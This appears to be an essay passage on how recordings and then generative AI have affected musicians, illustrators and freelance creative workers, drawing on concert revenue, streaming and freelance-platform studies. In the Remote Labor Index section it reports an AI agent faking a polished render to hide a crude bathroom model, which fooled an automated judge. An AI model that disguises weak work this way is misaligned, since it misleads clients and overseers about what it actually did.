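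Such loyalty can last for decades. By Econlib's count, ten of the fifteen top-earning touring acts of 2002 were relics of the baby boomers' teenage years. AC/DC, the Eagles and Bruce Springsteen were all in Pollstar's top ten in the first half of 2026. Oasis reunited in 2025 after more than fifteen years without touring, and Pollstar estimates that they took in $405 million.

Scarcity then pushes up the price, because a performer can only be on one stage at a time, while a record can reach everyone who wants it. Bigger venues ease the scarcity somewhat. The young Chaplin could play three music halls in an evening, whereas Coldplay sold 13.1 million tickets to 223 shows on a tour that began in March 2022, or nearly 59,000 a night. But Perri, following Rosen, notes that a concert gets worse for each listener as the audience grows, since most people would rather hear a band in a moderate-sized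 hall than in Yankee Stadium. Fans go to the stadium because the band isn't playing a moderate-sized hall, or because they couldn't get into one.

Ticket prices have risen accordingly. Conversable Economist's *Rock Music, Technology, and the Top 1%* (2013), a summary of a talk by Krueger, says that concert tickets had gone up by about 400% since the early 1980s and prices in general by about 150%, which means ticket prices roughly doubled in real terms. The cost disease could account for much of this increase, because a cost that rises 2% a year faster than other prices goes up by about 80% relative to them in thirty years. But it can't explain why the top acts' share of the money grew.

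### Recordings that sell tickets

A recording of a singer is a substitute for her concerts, but it also advertises them, because most of her fans first wanted to hear her live after hearing her recordings. For famous acts, the advertising seems to be worth more than the record sales. Connolly and Krueger report that the 35 top-earning acts that toured in 2002 made 7.5 times as much from touring as from record sales. The ratio is a little high because it includes only acts that toured that year. Paul McCartney grossed $64.9 million from concerts and $2.2 million from recordings, according to The Wilson Quarterly's *The End of Music?*.

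Americans spent $11.8 billion on recordings in 2003 and only $2.1 billion on concert tickets, but the record companies kept most of the recording money. A band might be entitled to between 50 cents and a dollar from a $15 CD, and the company deducted the cost of making and promoting the album from that share. A musician on those terms could lose a lot of record sales without much harm, as long as people still heard the songs and bought tickets.

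David Bowie predicted that "music itself is going to become like running water or electricity," a remark getAbstract quotes from Krueger's book, and he told musicians to prepare for a lot of touring.

Mortimer, Nosko and Sorensen (2012), in *Supply responses to digital distribution*, tested whether free recordings increase demand for concerts. They compared album sales and concert revenue before and after 1999, when Napster appeared and let people swap music files over the internet for free. They found that file-sharing reduced album sales but raised concert revenue for small artists, perhaps because more people had now heard of them. It made almost no difference to concert revenue for large artists, presumably because they were already well known.

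A comparison over time is imperfect because other things changed in those years. For instance, the internet also made it easier to find out when a small band was playing. The famous artists provide a partial check, because anything that made concerts more popular in general should have helped them too. So the result is decent evidence that a free recording can increase demand for the performer who made it.

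Small artists did not necessarily catch up. The Independent's *Lessons in Modern Rockonomics*, reporting on Krueger's figures from 2013, says that niche acts' share of concert sales was as tiny as it had been ten years earlier.

### Featured and incidental performance

A record advertises the people who play on it. When a bar plays a Coldplay song, Coldplay may sell another ticket, but the trio that used to play there has lost an evening's work. Cheap recordings could therefore enrich musicians whose names draw a crowd, by bringing them an audience, and put many more out of work by competing with those who accompanied a film, a meal or a dance.

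Most of the long-run evidence fits this division between featured performance, which grew at the top, and incidental performance, which shrank. Sold-out stadiums are therefore weak evidence against the earlier decline, because few of the cinema organists and hotel quintets could have filled one. However, there is much less evidence on incidental work than on stadium concerts, because Pollstar has box-office records for concerts and nobody keeps similar records for bands in restaurants.

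The division also has exceptions. Nearly all the ticketed concerts in small British venues are featured performances, yet they make little money, so being the main attraction protects an act only if enough people want to see it. The growth also extended beyond stadiums. Pollstar's largest percentage increase in revenue per show in 2025, 37.5%, was at theatres with 1,501 to 2,500 seats.

The British venues did cut back on free events, from 35.2% of their programme in 2024 to 24.2% in 2025. Free gigs are the closest thing most of them have to incidental music, because bar sales have to pay for the band. But the figures also include free comedy and other events, and many people who go to a free gig are there for the band. The venues said they made the change to steady their finances, and most of them have their own sound systems and could have played records for free at any time in the past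 fifty years.

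## Are generative tools already good enough for most buyers?

Jukeboxes replaced bands in many bars, although hardly anyone could have mistaken one for the other. A cheap substitute is good enough if most buyers choose it at the price, even if they can tell the difference. Many experiments on generative tools instead test whether people can tell AI work from human work, or which they prefer when neither is labeled. Fewer test what people choose or pay for once they know how it was made. The same song can do well on one of these tests and badly on another.

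### Telling AI music from human music

The best-known figure, that 97% of people can't tell AI music from human music, comes from a test of three songs, which are too few to represent AI music in general. The French streaming service Deezer (2025) commissioned the October 2025 survey of 9,000 adults in eight countries from the pollster Ipsos. Participants heard two AI songs and one human song, and 3% identified all three correctly. Random labelling would get all three right one time in eight, so 3% looks worse than guessing. Perhaps the AI songs sounded more human than the human one, or perhaps the survey counted people who were unsure as failing.

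*Echoes of Humanity* (Figueiredo, Martinelli and colleagues, 2025) reports a more careful test. The researchers paired songs that people had made with Suno and posted on Reddit with songs by independent musicians from a collection older than Suno, then played the pairs to 308 listeners. When listeners picked one song as the AI one, they were right 53% of the time for random pairs, which is no better than chance, 66% for similar songs, and 75% for similar songs with lyrics. These percentages leave out the 43% of answers in which listeners said that both songs were AI, that neither was, or that they didn't know. Many listeners cited the vocals as a reason for their choice.

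The 53% is closer to everyday listening, where people don't usually hear a matching human song for comparison. The Suno songs date from February 2025 or earlier, and newer ones are probably harder to spot.

### Preferences with and without labels

*When Music is Made by AI* (Friedrichsen, Schwarz and Clement, 2026) tested 1,248 German-speaking people in 2024 who regularly listened to pop or electronic dance music. Each heard either human or AI songs, and only some were told which. Those who weren't told liked the AI songs slightly more than the human ones and would pay about as much for them. Telling listeners that a song was AI-generated made them less keen to hear it again and less willing to pay for it.

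Friedrichsen, Schwarz and Clement add in the online magazine ProMarket that pop listeners account for most of this drop. In their earlier experiment, which had 425 participants and used only electronic dance music, a label did not lower ratings. Dance music fans may care less because, like the British clubbers who preferred records, they have long been used to music that no band could play.

Even when music is unlabelled, listeners guess who made it, which can slightly bias the results. In *Understanding Listener Perceptions of AI and Human-Composed Music in Emotional Applications* (2025), 34 participants preferred the AI version of a calm piece, and 32 of them believed a human had composed it. Those 32 might have liked it less if they had guessed correctly.

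Other experiments change only the label on a work, and their results conflict. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) describes a study in which 565 people found identical paintings less beautiful and less meaningful when the label said AI. In *Is there a “mind” behind the music?*, Wu and Holmes (2026) played short piano pieces to 300 Americans. Listeners imagined a story for 57% of the pieces labeled as human and 50% of those labeled as AI, and whether a human or AI had actually composed them made no clear difference.

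But in *Moral echoes* (2026), Fleckenstein, Paruzel-Czachura and colleagues told 400 people that a singer was either a human or an AI model, and found no difference in how they rated the songs. Listeners did give lower scores to songs by singers they thought had behaved immorally, so the ratings were sensitive enough to detect some effects. However, each person rated songs by both moral and immoral singers, but only by humans or only by AI, so a small effect of the AI label would have been harder to detect. *Know Your Author* (2026) likewise found that an AI label did not reliably change how much readers liked a very short story.

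One possible explanation is that people give extra credit for human work rather than mark AI work down. In *Perception of AI-Generated Music* (2025), listeners' average liking score for music was 2.87 when it was labelled as AI, 2.89 when it had no label and 3.15 when it was labelled as a soundtrack. The soundtrack label may also have reminded people of films they enjoyed, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of human authorship. But MIT Sloan describes a similar result for other kinds of content, where people favoured human work without disliking AI work. If this explanation is right, a musician gains more by advertising that she is human than by forcing Suno's users to label their songs.

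### Paying for a story

Giving a rating is free, so ratings are a poor guide to what people will pay. Abel and Johnson (2025) measured both in *AI Bias for Creative Writing*. They had GPT-4 write a short story in the style of the novelist Jason Brown, then gave it to 654 Americans. Half believed Brown had written it, and the other half learned ChatGPT had.

The story stopped partway through. Participants then said how much of a 50-cent bonus they would give up to read the ending, and how many minutes they would spend typing out text for it. To give them a reason to answer honestly, the experimenters then drew an amount at random, and anyone who had offered at least that much gave up the drawn amount and read the ending.

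Readers who thought the story was by AI rated it clearly lower than those who thought it was by a human, especially for authenticity and literary merit. But the two groups' average offers differed by only 0.2 cents, or about 1%, and the time they would work differed by less than 2%. Both groups spent nearly the same time reading. About 37% of participants said they would pay more for human writing, yet even among them the label made no clear difference to the offers.

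Abel and Johnson's participants had already read half the story and wanted to know how it ended, whereas someone choosing a book in a shop might avoid the AI one without opening it. *Liking Without Endorsing* supports this possibility for music, reporting that people expect less from AI music before hearing it but care less about who made it afterwards. The participants also had no human-written story to buy instead. The experiment therefore shows that people who say they prefer human work don't necessarily pay for it, but not how many would choose a $3 AI novel over a $12 human one.

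### What people stream

Deezer received about 10,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day in early 2025, according to The Star's *AI-generated music now makes up 44% of new songs on Deezer* (2026). By October 2026 it was receiving nearly 90,000 a day, which on peak days was more than half of all new tracks. Yet AI tracks account for only 1–3% of streams, according to Deezer's announcement *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (Wendel, 2026). Even that overstates their audience, because up to 85% of their streams in 2025 were fraudulent, which usually means that software was playing them to collect royalties. If the share is still that high, plays of AI tracks by real listeners make up between 0.15% and 0.45% of all streams.

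The gap between uploads and streams is less surprising given that most human musicians' tracks also go almost unheard. Advanced Television's *How the music Industry is battling AI music flood* reports that about 90% of the 230 million tracks on streaming services get fewer than 1,000 streams a year, while the top 0.2% get most of the listening. The number of uploads reflects how cheap it has become to make a track rather than demand for it.

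Deezer also leaves the AI tracks it detects out of its automatic recommendations and its own playlists, so listeners mostly find them by searching, following a link or playing something they have already saved. The 1–3% figure therefore measures how much AI music people play when Deezer doesn't suggest it, and they might play far more if it did. The figure also leaves out songs made only partly with AI and any that the detector misses. Deezer's research team has acknowledged that the detector recognises only songs from certain tools. The team's head told Michigan Public (2025) that much of the AI music uploaded was essentially spam.

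Advanced Television puts AI music at less than 1% of streams across the industry, so Deezer's filters may not be the main reason for AI music's low share there. But an industry-wide figure is harder to trust, because Apple Music and Spotify rely on record labels and distributors to declare that they have used AI, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Listeners engage less deeply with music labeled as AI*. The Velvet Sundown, a "band" on Spotify, passed a million monthly listeners before its operators confirmed that its music was AI-generated. Deezer's chief executive says that 43% of people who switch to Deezer from other services already have AI tracks in their playlists, according to The Decoder's *Free Deezer tool lets users on any streaming service check their playlists*. However, a single AI track in a playlist of hundreds is enough for a person to be counted.

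Listeners say they are wary of AI music. In the Ipsos survey, 45% of streaming users wanted to filter it out, and Chorus.fm's *Survey Says Users Want AI-Music Disclosure* quotes a Reuters report that 40% would skip it. Michigan Public's *AI music is flooding streaming platforms* (2026) reports that the research firm Luminate found net interest in AI music fell from −13% to −20% between May and November 2025. About a third of people were indifferent. Deezer plans to let users remove AI music from their search results before the end of 2026. How many people use this option will be better evidence than a survey, although many people never change a setting even when they would like the result.

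Price may matter more than any of this. Recordings displaced bands partly because they were much cheaper, but a Deezer subscriber pays the same whether she plays an AI song or a human one, so an AI song has to be better than the human songs on the service. AI's low share of streams is therefore weak evidence about whether it is good enough for buyers who would save money by using it.

### Music for shops, advertisements and television

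*Will all music heard in stores soon be AI?* (Neerman, 2025) reports that the Belgian DIY chain Brico and some Belgian Carrefour supermarkets already play AI music. The French Carrefour group plans to switch completely to AI music between 2026 and 2028. The main attraction is that shops save money because they owe no royalties. Belga's *Retail chains turn to AI-generated music, sparking fears for artists' income* adds that they can also order music to suit a season or a particular shop.

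A shop that switches from licensed music to AI music saves a modest amount. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce lists licensed music services for businesses that start at $25 and $39 a month. If the $25 service charges per shop, a chain with 1,000 shops would pay $300,000 a year. According to radar.ph, small businesses in the Philippines pay 9,000 to more than 20,000 pesos a year to play licensed music, and barber shops, cafés and petrol stations there are turning to AI music to avoid the fee. AI music services charge too, so owners don't save the whole amount.

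But even a small saving is enough reason to switch if nobody shops elsewhere because of the music. A supermarket manager would lose almost no customers by switching, unlike a bar owner who drops his band, and shoppers don't get to choose between labelled songs.

Few of these shops would otherwise have hired a band, so AI music is replacing recordings, which were themselves a cheap substitute for live music. Musicians lose royalties rather than bookings. Sabam, the Belgian society that collects royalties, warns that local musicians could lose up to a quarter of their income, but Sabam has a stake in the matter and the figure is a prediction. Belga also reports that several other European countries are moving away from AI music in shops, so the switch may not be permanent everywhere.

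Advertisers can measure whether the music matters by counting clicks. *Generative AI-enabled music generation in marketing and consumer response* (Iversen, 2026) tested AI and human music in online advertisements and found no statistically significant difference in how often people clicked. In a separate survey, people rated the AI music lower for creativity but higher for melodiousness and for following the brief. An advertiser who only wants clicks has little reason to pay extra for more creative music. Clicks don't show whether the music affects what people think of a brand years later.

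The music-monitoring company BMAT (2021) found that production music, which composers write in advance for programme-makers to license, made up almost 40% of the music time on the British television channels it studied. AI music has also reached television. López-Ayala, Garcia de la Cruz and colleagues (2026) collected about 20 hours of it, from programmes broadcast between January 2025 and March 2026, for *Assessing AI-generated music detection in real-world broadcast monitoring*.

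Nobody can yet say how much more AI music there is. López-Ayala and colleagues tested two detectors using a score that penalises both missed AI music and false alarms, where 1 is perfect. Both scored 0.99 on clean recordings, but the better one scored only 0.47 on real broadcasts, where people often talk over the music. AI music is therefore hardest to count in broadcasts, where audiences are also least likely to notice it.

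With pictures, too, the audience and the buyer can be different people. ECU's *Research reveals consumers value human-created art over AI art* (2026) reports that people placed a higher value on human artwork. That should help a painter who sells to collectors, but it offers less protection to an illustrator whose picture goes beside an article, because the publisher chooses the picture, as publishers did with wood engravings.

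### Can AI do a freelancer's whole job?

A supermarket can use almost any pleasant tune, but a client who commissions an animation needs one that fits the brief. The Remote Labor Index (Ren, Hausenloy and colleagues, 2025) tests AI agents on projects that clients had paid freelancers to do. Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* lists 240 projects from 23 kinds of freelance work, representing more than 6,000 hours. They include graphic design, animation and audio, as well as architecture, data analysis and software. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* puts their total value at $144,000, an average of $600 each.

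One client wanted a new 3D model of an engagement ring with a different cut of stone. Another wanted a one-minute cartoon advertisement for a tree-care company, to go with a voice recording. A third wanted a floor plan and pictures of a redesigned bathroom, based on a scanned plan, photographs and measurements. The agent gets the same brief and files as the freelancer did. Human judges compare the two results, and the agent succeeds if they judge its work to be at least as good as the freelancer's.

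In October 2025 the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. By July 2026, Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. In November 2026, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Fable 5.2 had reached 41.3%, about twice the score of the next-best models in its comparison.

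These success rates are for freelance work in general, not for creative work. Agents' results vary a lot between projects, and projects that take people longer are not necessarily harder for agents. In July, the Center for AI Safety noted that models could produce in minutes digital art that would take a person hours, but still couldn't transcribe music, which a skilled musician can do quickly.

Clients would also have to check the work. In the bathroom project, GPT-5.5 produced a crude 3D model and then used an image generator to fake an attractive picture of the finished room. A client who looked only at the picture might have accepted it. An automated judge wrongly accepted enough work to give GPT-5.5 a success rate of 17.9%, while human judges gave it 6.3%.

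An agent can still be worth trying if it fails on most projects. The July tests capped spending at $150 a project for Fable 5. Suppose a client spends that much on an agent for each project and hires a $600 freelancer whenever it fails. If the agent succeeds on 15.8% of projects, the client spends an average of $655 a project, more than hiring the freelancer straight away. If it succeeds on 41.3%, the average falls to $502. At these prices, trying an agent first saves money if it succeeds on more than a quarter of projects. Fable 5.2 succeeds often enough to save the client money, provided it costs no more to run than Fable 5.

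Checking the work would use up some of the $98 saving, especially for clients who can't open a 3D model themselves. But the judges counted an agent's work as a success only if it was at least as good as the professional's. Some clients would rather pay $150 for a slightly worse cartoon than $600 for a better one, so the index understates how often the agent is good enough for them.

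## What has happened to creative workers' jobs and pay since 2022?

Clients clearly need fewer freelance writers now that AI models can give them a usable draft. A large share of writing jobs on online freelance platforms has disappeared since ChatGPT came out in November 2022. Artists who work without AI have also lost sales on at least one large image marketplace since it began accepting AI images. But graphic design work has held up better than an early study suggested, and average earnings in the American artistic occupations most exposed to language models showed no clear fall up to 2023.

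The best evidence comes from markets that AI has only partly entered, because researchers can compare changes in the part it entered with changes in the rest, as Koenig did with television.

### A stock-image site that admitted AI pictures

In December 2022 a large stock-image marketplace announced that it would accept AI images if sellers labelled them. It did not allow AI images of real brands because of copyright concerns. Samuel Goldberg and Tai Lam compared searches that could return AI images, such as "tennis ball", with searches for brand names that could not, such as Starbucks.

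In their latest estimates, published in Kellogg School of Management's *AI & Innovation Speaker Series* (2026), total sales rose by 82%, while sales of images made without AI fell by 28%. A search term with 100 sales before the change would have 182 afterwards, 72 of non-AI images and 110 of AI images. Buyers therefore gained a lot, and AI images made up most sales even though all of them were labelled.

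The number of artists selling non-AI pictures fell by 29%, and the number of new non-AI pictures by 15%. These estimates imply that the artists who carried on without AI each sold about as much as before, but had to upload roughly a fifth more pictures to do it. Some of the artists who stopped selling non-AI pictures may have switched to AI rather than given up, in which case their income could have risen.

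The site sets a single price for all pictures and pays artists a third of it (Goldberg and Lam, 2025, *Generative AI in Equilibrium*). A 28% fall in sales therefore cuts artists' income from those pictures by about 28%. Because the site sets the price, artists also could not keep customers by charging less, as a freelancer might.

The size of these effects is uncertain. In the 2025 version of the study, total sales rose by only 39%, and the number of non-AI artists fell by 23%. The site's sales records are private, so Goldberg and Lam had to measure sales by whether a picture had ever sold. The brand pictures are also an imperfect comparison, since before the change 82% of new brand pictures sold, compared with 24% of other new pictures. If photographers driven out of other subjects moved into brands, the gap between the two groups would exaggerate the losses. But in both versions of the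 study, people who sold pictures without AI did worse while the market as a whole grew.

The findings on variety have changed more. The 2025 version estimated that variety rose by 28% to 35%, depending on the measure. The newer version reports that AI pictures tend to look alike, which may limit their value, and that non-AI artists have moved into niches. Those niches may not protect them for long. In 2025, Goldberg and Lam found some small markets where nearly all new pictures were AI-made. Non-AI artists fared better in pictures of people, possibly because sellers need legal permission to use a person's likeness.

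### Two sites for anime art

NovelAI, a company that sells AI writing tools, launched an image generator for anime-style art on 3 October 2022. Three days later hackers leaked the model, so anyone with a suitable computer could run it for free. Researchers have studied what happened next on two sites and reached quite different conclusions.

The first is Pixiv, where artists post illustrations and comics for fans. Within weeks, AI made 22% of new illustrations but only 4% of new comics, because the generator could not keep a character looking the same from panel to panel. *Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators?* (Kim, Jin and Lee, 2026) compared established illustrators with established comic artists, excluding the fewer than 0.5% who took up AI. Illustrators' uploads fell by 10.1% relative to those of comic artists, and by 14.3% among artists who linked to a page where they sold subscriptions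 or other work.

Pixiv artists earn money mostly by attracting fans who then pay for extra pictures or commission their own. Artists who post less may therefore earn less, but Kim and colleagues have no income data. They found that after the launch artists posted less and also got less attention, with fewer bookmarks per illustration.

Uploads fell most among artists who drew characters from the franchises with the most AI pictures, which suggests that competition from AI was one reason for the decline. These artists also began to avoid the tags most common on AI pictures and to draw characters from more franchises. Artists might also have stopped posting because they did not want AI companies to train on their work.

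The second site is a Chinese platform where customers commission pictures from artists. *The Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Market Equilibrium* (Zhang, Yuan and Xiong, 2023) compares anime character portraits, which a leaked AI model could make, with wallpaper pictures, which it did not make. The paper reports that after the leak, the average price of a portrait fell by 64%, the number of orders rose by 121% and total revenue rose by 56%. Artists who had joined before the leak won 97% of the later orders.

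These three figures can't all be ordinary percentages, because a 64% price cut with 121% more orders would reduce revenue by about 20%. They are consistent if they are changes in logarithms, which economists often use and sometimes misreport as percentages. In that case, the price fell by about 47%, orders more than tripled, and revenue rose by about 75%.

On either reading, this is the most encouraging result for artists in the literature. Demand would have been about as elastic as Bessen estimates it was for American cotton in 1810, so total revenue rose as prices fell. Nearly all the growth came from individuals ordering pictures for personal use, while commercial orders hardly changed. But an artist had to complete about twice as many portraits to earn the same amount. Whether artists were better off depends on how much time AI saved them, and Zhang and colleagues did not measure working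 hours. If AI cut the time for each portrait by more than 70%, artists as a group would have worked fewer hours even with three times the orders.

The data also stop in February 2023, less than five months after the leak, so they can't show what happened once customers learned to make their own portraits. The 97% figure has the same limitation, because newcomers had little time to build a reputation.

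### Freelance platforms

The newest figures on freelancing come from Upwork, a site where businesses post projects and freelancers bid for them. *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (Chin, Kala and colleagues, 2026) reports that posts for content writing fell more than twice as fast as posts overall between early 2023 and early 2025. Posts for video and animation grew by about a third relative to all posts.

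The table shows how the shares of creative work changed over the following year. The 2025 figures are calculated from the later share and the reported change.

| Category | Share of Upwork posts, first half of 2025 | First half of 2026 | Change in share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content writing | 1.84% | 1.27% | −31% |
| Professional and business writing | 0.51% | 0.41% | −20% |
| Art and illustration | 1.24% | 1.10% | −11% |
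| Graphic, editorial and presentation design | 10.61% | 10.47% | −1% |
| Video and animation | 8.60% | 9.98% | +16% |

Writers' share of posts on the site was still falling three years after ChatGPT appeared, so the early losses were not temporary. Illustrators' share was falling more slowly, and graphic designers' share was hardly falling at all. However, a category's share can rise while its number of posts falls, if total posts on the site are falling faster.

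Chin and colleagues work for OpenAI and Upwork, and both companies would like freelancers to have a future alongside AI. They stress that fixed-price posts involving AI offer budgets about 52% higher than similar posts. But hourly rates were only 1.5% higher, so clients were mainly buying more hours. The largest group of AI-related tasks was building chatbots and machine-learning models, which does little to help illustrators.

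They also compared what people do with ChatGPT with what clients post on Upwork. Of 63 kinds of work, 43 fitted the expected pattern, in which work often done with ChatGPT lost share on Upwork and work seldom done with it gained share. Of the other 20, 14 lost share even though people seldom used ChatGPT for them. Something other than ChatGPT must have caused at least some of the changes.

### The early freelance studies

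Most of the best-known figures on AI and freelancers come from the first months after the tools appeared. They are based on better comparisons than those in the Upwork report, but they measure the effect of models much weaker than today's.

*Winners and losers of generative AI* (Teutloff, Einsiedler and colleagues, 2025) estimated what demand for different skills would have been without ChatGPT. In *Who is AI replacing?*, Demirci, Hannane and Zhu (2025) studied job posts from July 2021 to July 2023 on a large, unnamed global platform. They compared writing, coding and image jobs with data entry, audio and video jobs, which they expected AI to affect less. In Brookings' *Is generative AI a job killer?*, Xiang Hui, Oren Reshef and Luofeng Zhou summarise their 2024 study of Upwork freelancers. Their comparison group included people who did administrative work, data entry and video editing.

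| Study | Measure | Change relative to the comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Teutloff and colleagues | Demand for skills such as writing and translation | −20% to −50% |
| Demirci and colleagues | Posts for writing and coding jobs | −21% |
| Demirci and colleagues | Posts for image jobs | −17% |
| Hui and colleagues | New monthly contracts per freelancer in text work | −2% |
| Hui and colleagues | Monthly earnings per freelancer in text work | −5% |

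In a 2024 draft, Demirci and colleagues estimated the fall for writing alone at 30%. Hui and his co-authors found that freelancers whose work image generators could do lost about as much as those who did text work.

The losses in the last two rows look much smaller than the others, mainly because the studies count different things. Clients often post a job and hire nobody, and in the data used by Demirci and colleagues as few as a quarter of posts led to a hire. The number of freelancers can also change. If 20% of jobs disappear and 20% of freelancers stop looking for them, those who remain have as many jobs per person as before. A 2025 review, *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence*, describes an early study in which the number of active freelancers in writing and translation fell, though more slowly than the number of jobs.

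The effect was also still growing when the Upwork data ended, six to eight months after each tool's release. The 2% and 5% figures are averages over a period when many clients had not yet tried ChatGPT, so they are a poor guide to losses in 2026.

### How solid is the 17% fall in image jobs?

The 17% figure is much less reliable than the one for writing. In the 2024 draft, graphic design and 3D modelling rose from 27.6% of all posts in the sample before image generators arrived to 30.2% afterwards, while the three comparison categories rose from 12.2% to 13.5%. There were 2.27 image jobs for every comparison job before and 2.24 after, a relative fall of about 1%.

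The difference seems to come from how the study averages. Demirci and colleagues grouped the posts by week, category and country, then analysed the logarithm of each group's total. A country with a few design jobs a week therefore counts as much as the United States, and audio services, with about 1% of posts, count as much as data entry. This is a reasonable way to estimate what happened in a typical country, but it doesn't measure the total number of design jobs lost, which may have been very small.

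The same check on writing gives a relative fall of about 29%, close to the published 30%. The evidence of losses is therefore stronger for writers than for designers, whose measured losses depend on the method. The recent Upwork figures, in which graphic design kept nearly all of its share, are consistent with this.

### Experienced freelancers

High ratings did not protect freelancers from the early losses. Hui and colleagues found that freelancers with the best records lost more contracts and more income than others in the same occupation. They suggest that AI lets weaker freelancers produce work close to the standard of top ones, so clients have less reason to pay extra. In *From Producing to Validating*, Rajpal (2026) calls the evidence that top freelancers were hit hardest only suggestive, but it is fairly clear that they were not spared. On Pixiv too, the most productive 1% of illustrators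 cut back disproportionately.

Beginners have lost out in a different part of the market. Teutloff and colleagues found that demand grew for some skills that complement AI, including a 24% rise for machine-learning programming, but that clients seeking complementary skills wanted fewer novices. A top-rated copywriter could therefore lose her premium while a beginner struggled to get hired for work that AI could not do.

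Demirci and colleagues found that the writing and coding jobs still on offer were more complex and better paid. That doesn't mean pay for the same work has risen. If clients stop posting $50 jobs for blog articles but keep posting $500 jobs for reports, average pay rises without anyone earning more.

Chin and colleagues cite research by Yiu and others which found that the freelancers most exposed to AI moved away from their old work and bid for more valuable contracts, although specialised skills made this harder. The job-post figures count a writer who moves successfully into marketing as a loss to writing, so those figures overstate how much income people lost.

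### Artists in ordinary employment

An early effect is most likely to appear on freelance sites, because a client can stop posting jobs without dismissing anyone. *The Labor Market Effect of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Artists* (Makridis, 2026, *Journal of Cultural Economics*) covers the wider American market. It ranks artistic occupations by how many of their tasks a language model could do or help with. It then compares the more exposed occupations with the less exposed from 2017 to 2024, using employers' payroll figures and a household survey that includes the self-employed.

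He found no clear fall in earnings through 2023, and some of his estimates show a slight rise. In some of his calculations, employment grew more slowly in the more exposed occupations in 2023, but in others it did not. Hours changed more clearly than pay, which he thinks may reflect artists trying out more ideas and drafts without earning more. In a separate panel of workers, artists mostly used AI for early stages such as brainstorming and drafting.

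This is the best evidence against a general collapse in artists' pay, and it covers many people who never use Upwork. But the ranking measures exposure to language models, not image generators. An illustrator whose clients have switched to Midjourney could count as less exposed than a writer and end up in the comparison group. That would hide losses among illustrators and make losses among writers look smaller.

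Average earnings also cover only people who still have the job, so they can rise when the lowest-paid workers leave. The earnings results stop in 2023, before most of the improvement in generative tools, so they wouldn't show a later fall.

### Correcting what the machine made

Some freelancers now get paid to correct AI output. Financial News' *Jobs Taken by AI, Created Thanks to AI* (2025) describes a graphic designer in Spain who lost work to AI, then got commissions to fix AI images with messy lines and meaningless lettering. Engravers who touched up early halftone plates were in much the same position.

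Translators have the longest experience of this. According to Rajpal, their work moved from translating to correcting machine drafts well before ChatGPT, and correcting paid a lower rate. Suppose a translator gets $300 for translating a text, which takes ten hours, or $180 for correcting a machine's version. If the correction takes five hours, her hourly pay rises from $30 to $36. If it takes eight, because mistakes in fluent text are hard to spot, her hourly pay falls to $22.50. Rajpal argues that correcting can take more care than translating, but his position paper gives no figures for hours or earnings.

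This history makes it harder to measure how generative AI affected translators. Demirci and colleagues left translation out of their main comparison because tools such as Google Translate had already affected it. The large fall that Teutloff and colleagues found may therefore include part of an older decline, depending on how well they estimated what would have happened without ChatGPT.

### What creative workers say

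Surveys can reach people whom platform data miss, and can ask about income directly. Their results vary widely, mostly because different people answer them.

*How Professional Visual Artists are Negotiating Generative AI in the Workplace* (Jiang, Taylor and Agnew, 2026) surveyed 378 artists, over half of them in the United States, between October 2025 and January 2026. Of these, 54% said AI had reduced their income and 43% said it had made no difference, but 90% said it had reduced their opportunities to earn. Most (61%) said it had disrupted their employment or business, and a third had seen clients or bosses expect faster work.

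Almost all of these artists (99%) also disliked generative AI, including 92% who disliked it strongly, and 85% never used it in their work. Most of them found the survey through social media posts by people in the first author's network, and they knew that it was about AI's effect on their workplace. Jiang and colleagues warn that this may have attracted people with strong or negative views. If 30% of all artists had lost income, for example, and those artists were three times as likely as others to fill in the survey, 56% of the answers would report a loss.

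Japanese surveys give lower figures. The newspaper *Nikkei* and a freelancers' association surveyed about 300 people, including illustrators and webtoon artists, in March and April 2026. Of these, 22% said AI had reduced their income in the past year, most often because companies had placed fewer orders, according to Asia Business Daily's *AI Impact*. In a survey by the Freelance League of Japan, about 12% of creative workers reported losing income to generative AI, according to The Decoder's *One in ten Japanese creatives loses income to generative AI*. Only 2.7% had lost more than half their income.

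These surveys may also miss some of the worst losses. An illustrator who has given up and found work in a shop is unlikely to see a survey of illustrators. People who do answer can rarely be sure why a client stopped hiring them. A company may say it now uses AI when it has really cut its budget, or it may switch to AI without saying so.

Interviews are better at showing how AI affects a negotiation. For *Using the Tool That Replaces You*, Hasan (2026) interviewed 30 Bangladeshi freelancers in the summer of 2025. Twenty-one used generative AI themselves. Sixteen, including 13 of the users, said it was replacing freelance work. One woman said clients offered her less and told her, "I can do this with AI, too." Such a threat is enough to lower the price, even if the client doesn't use AI or isn't able to.

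One student said freelancers he knew had once refused to design a logo for less than five dollars, but people now did it for one to three. He blamed inexperienced freelancers first, and then AI and design templates such as Canva's. Hasan argues that each freelancer has good reason to adopt AI, but prices fall once everyone works faster. Only three of the 30 interviewees talked directly about falling prices, and 25 of the 30 were students, so the interviews can't show how common this is.

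Effects on musicians and voice actors are harder to assess. Demirci and colleagues included audio jobs in their comparison group, assuming that AI had little effect on those jobs. That was probably reasonable in early 2023, but it means the best-known freelance figures include no estimate for people who sell music or voice recordings. A repeat of the study now would need a different comparison group. Data entry, including transcription, has also lost share on Upwork, falling from about 1.4% of posts to 1.1% in the year to early 2026.

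### Other reasons for the losses

The effect of generative tools is hard to measure because the economy was also changing when they arrived. Remote work had boomed in the pandemic and was still plentiful in July 2021, when the data used by Demirci and colleagues begin. The US Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, shortly before image generators became widely available. Job posts then fell in all eight categories the study tracked, including data entry. Anyone who simply compared the number of jobs before and after ChatGPT would wrongly attribute the whole decline to AI.

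Comparing categories removes this problem only if the slump hit them equally, and it may not have. Start-ups depend on cheap borrowing, and they need logos and websites more than data entry. The Decoder's *Generative AI reduces demand for some freelance jobs* points out that the fall in image jobs coincided with a crisis in the games industry, which employs many 3D artists. Strikes by Hollywood's writers and actors disrupted film and television work in 2023. Demand for online video may have been growing for reasons unrelated to AI, which would make other jobs look worse by comparison.

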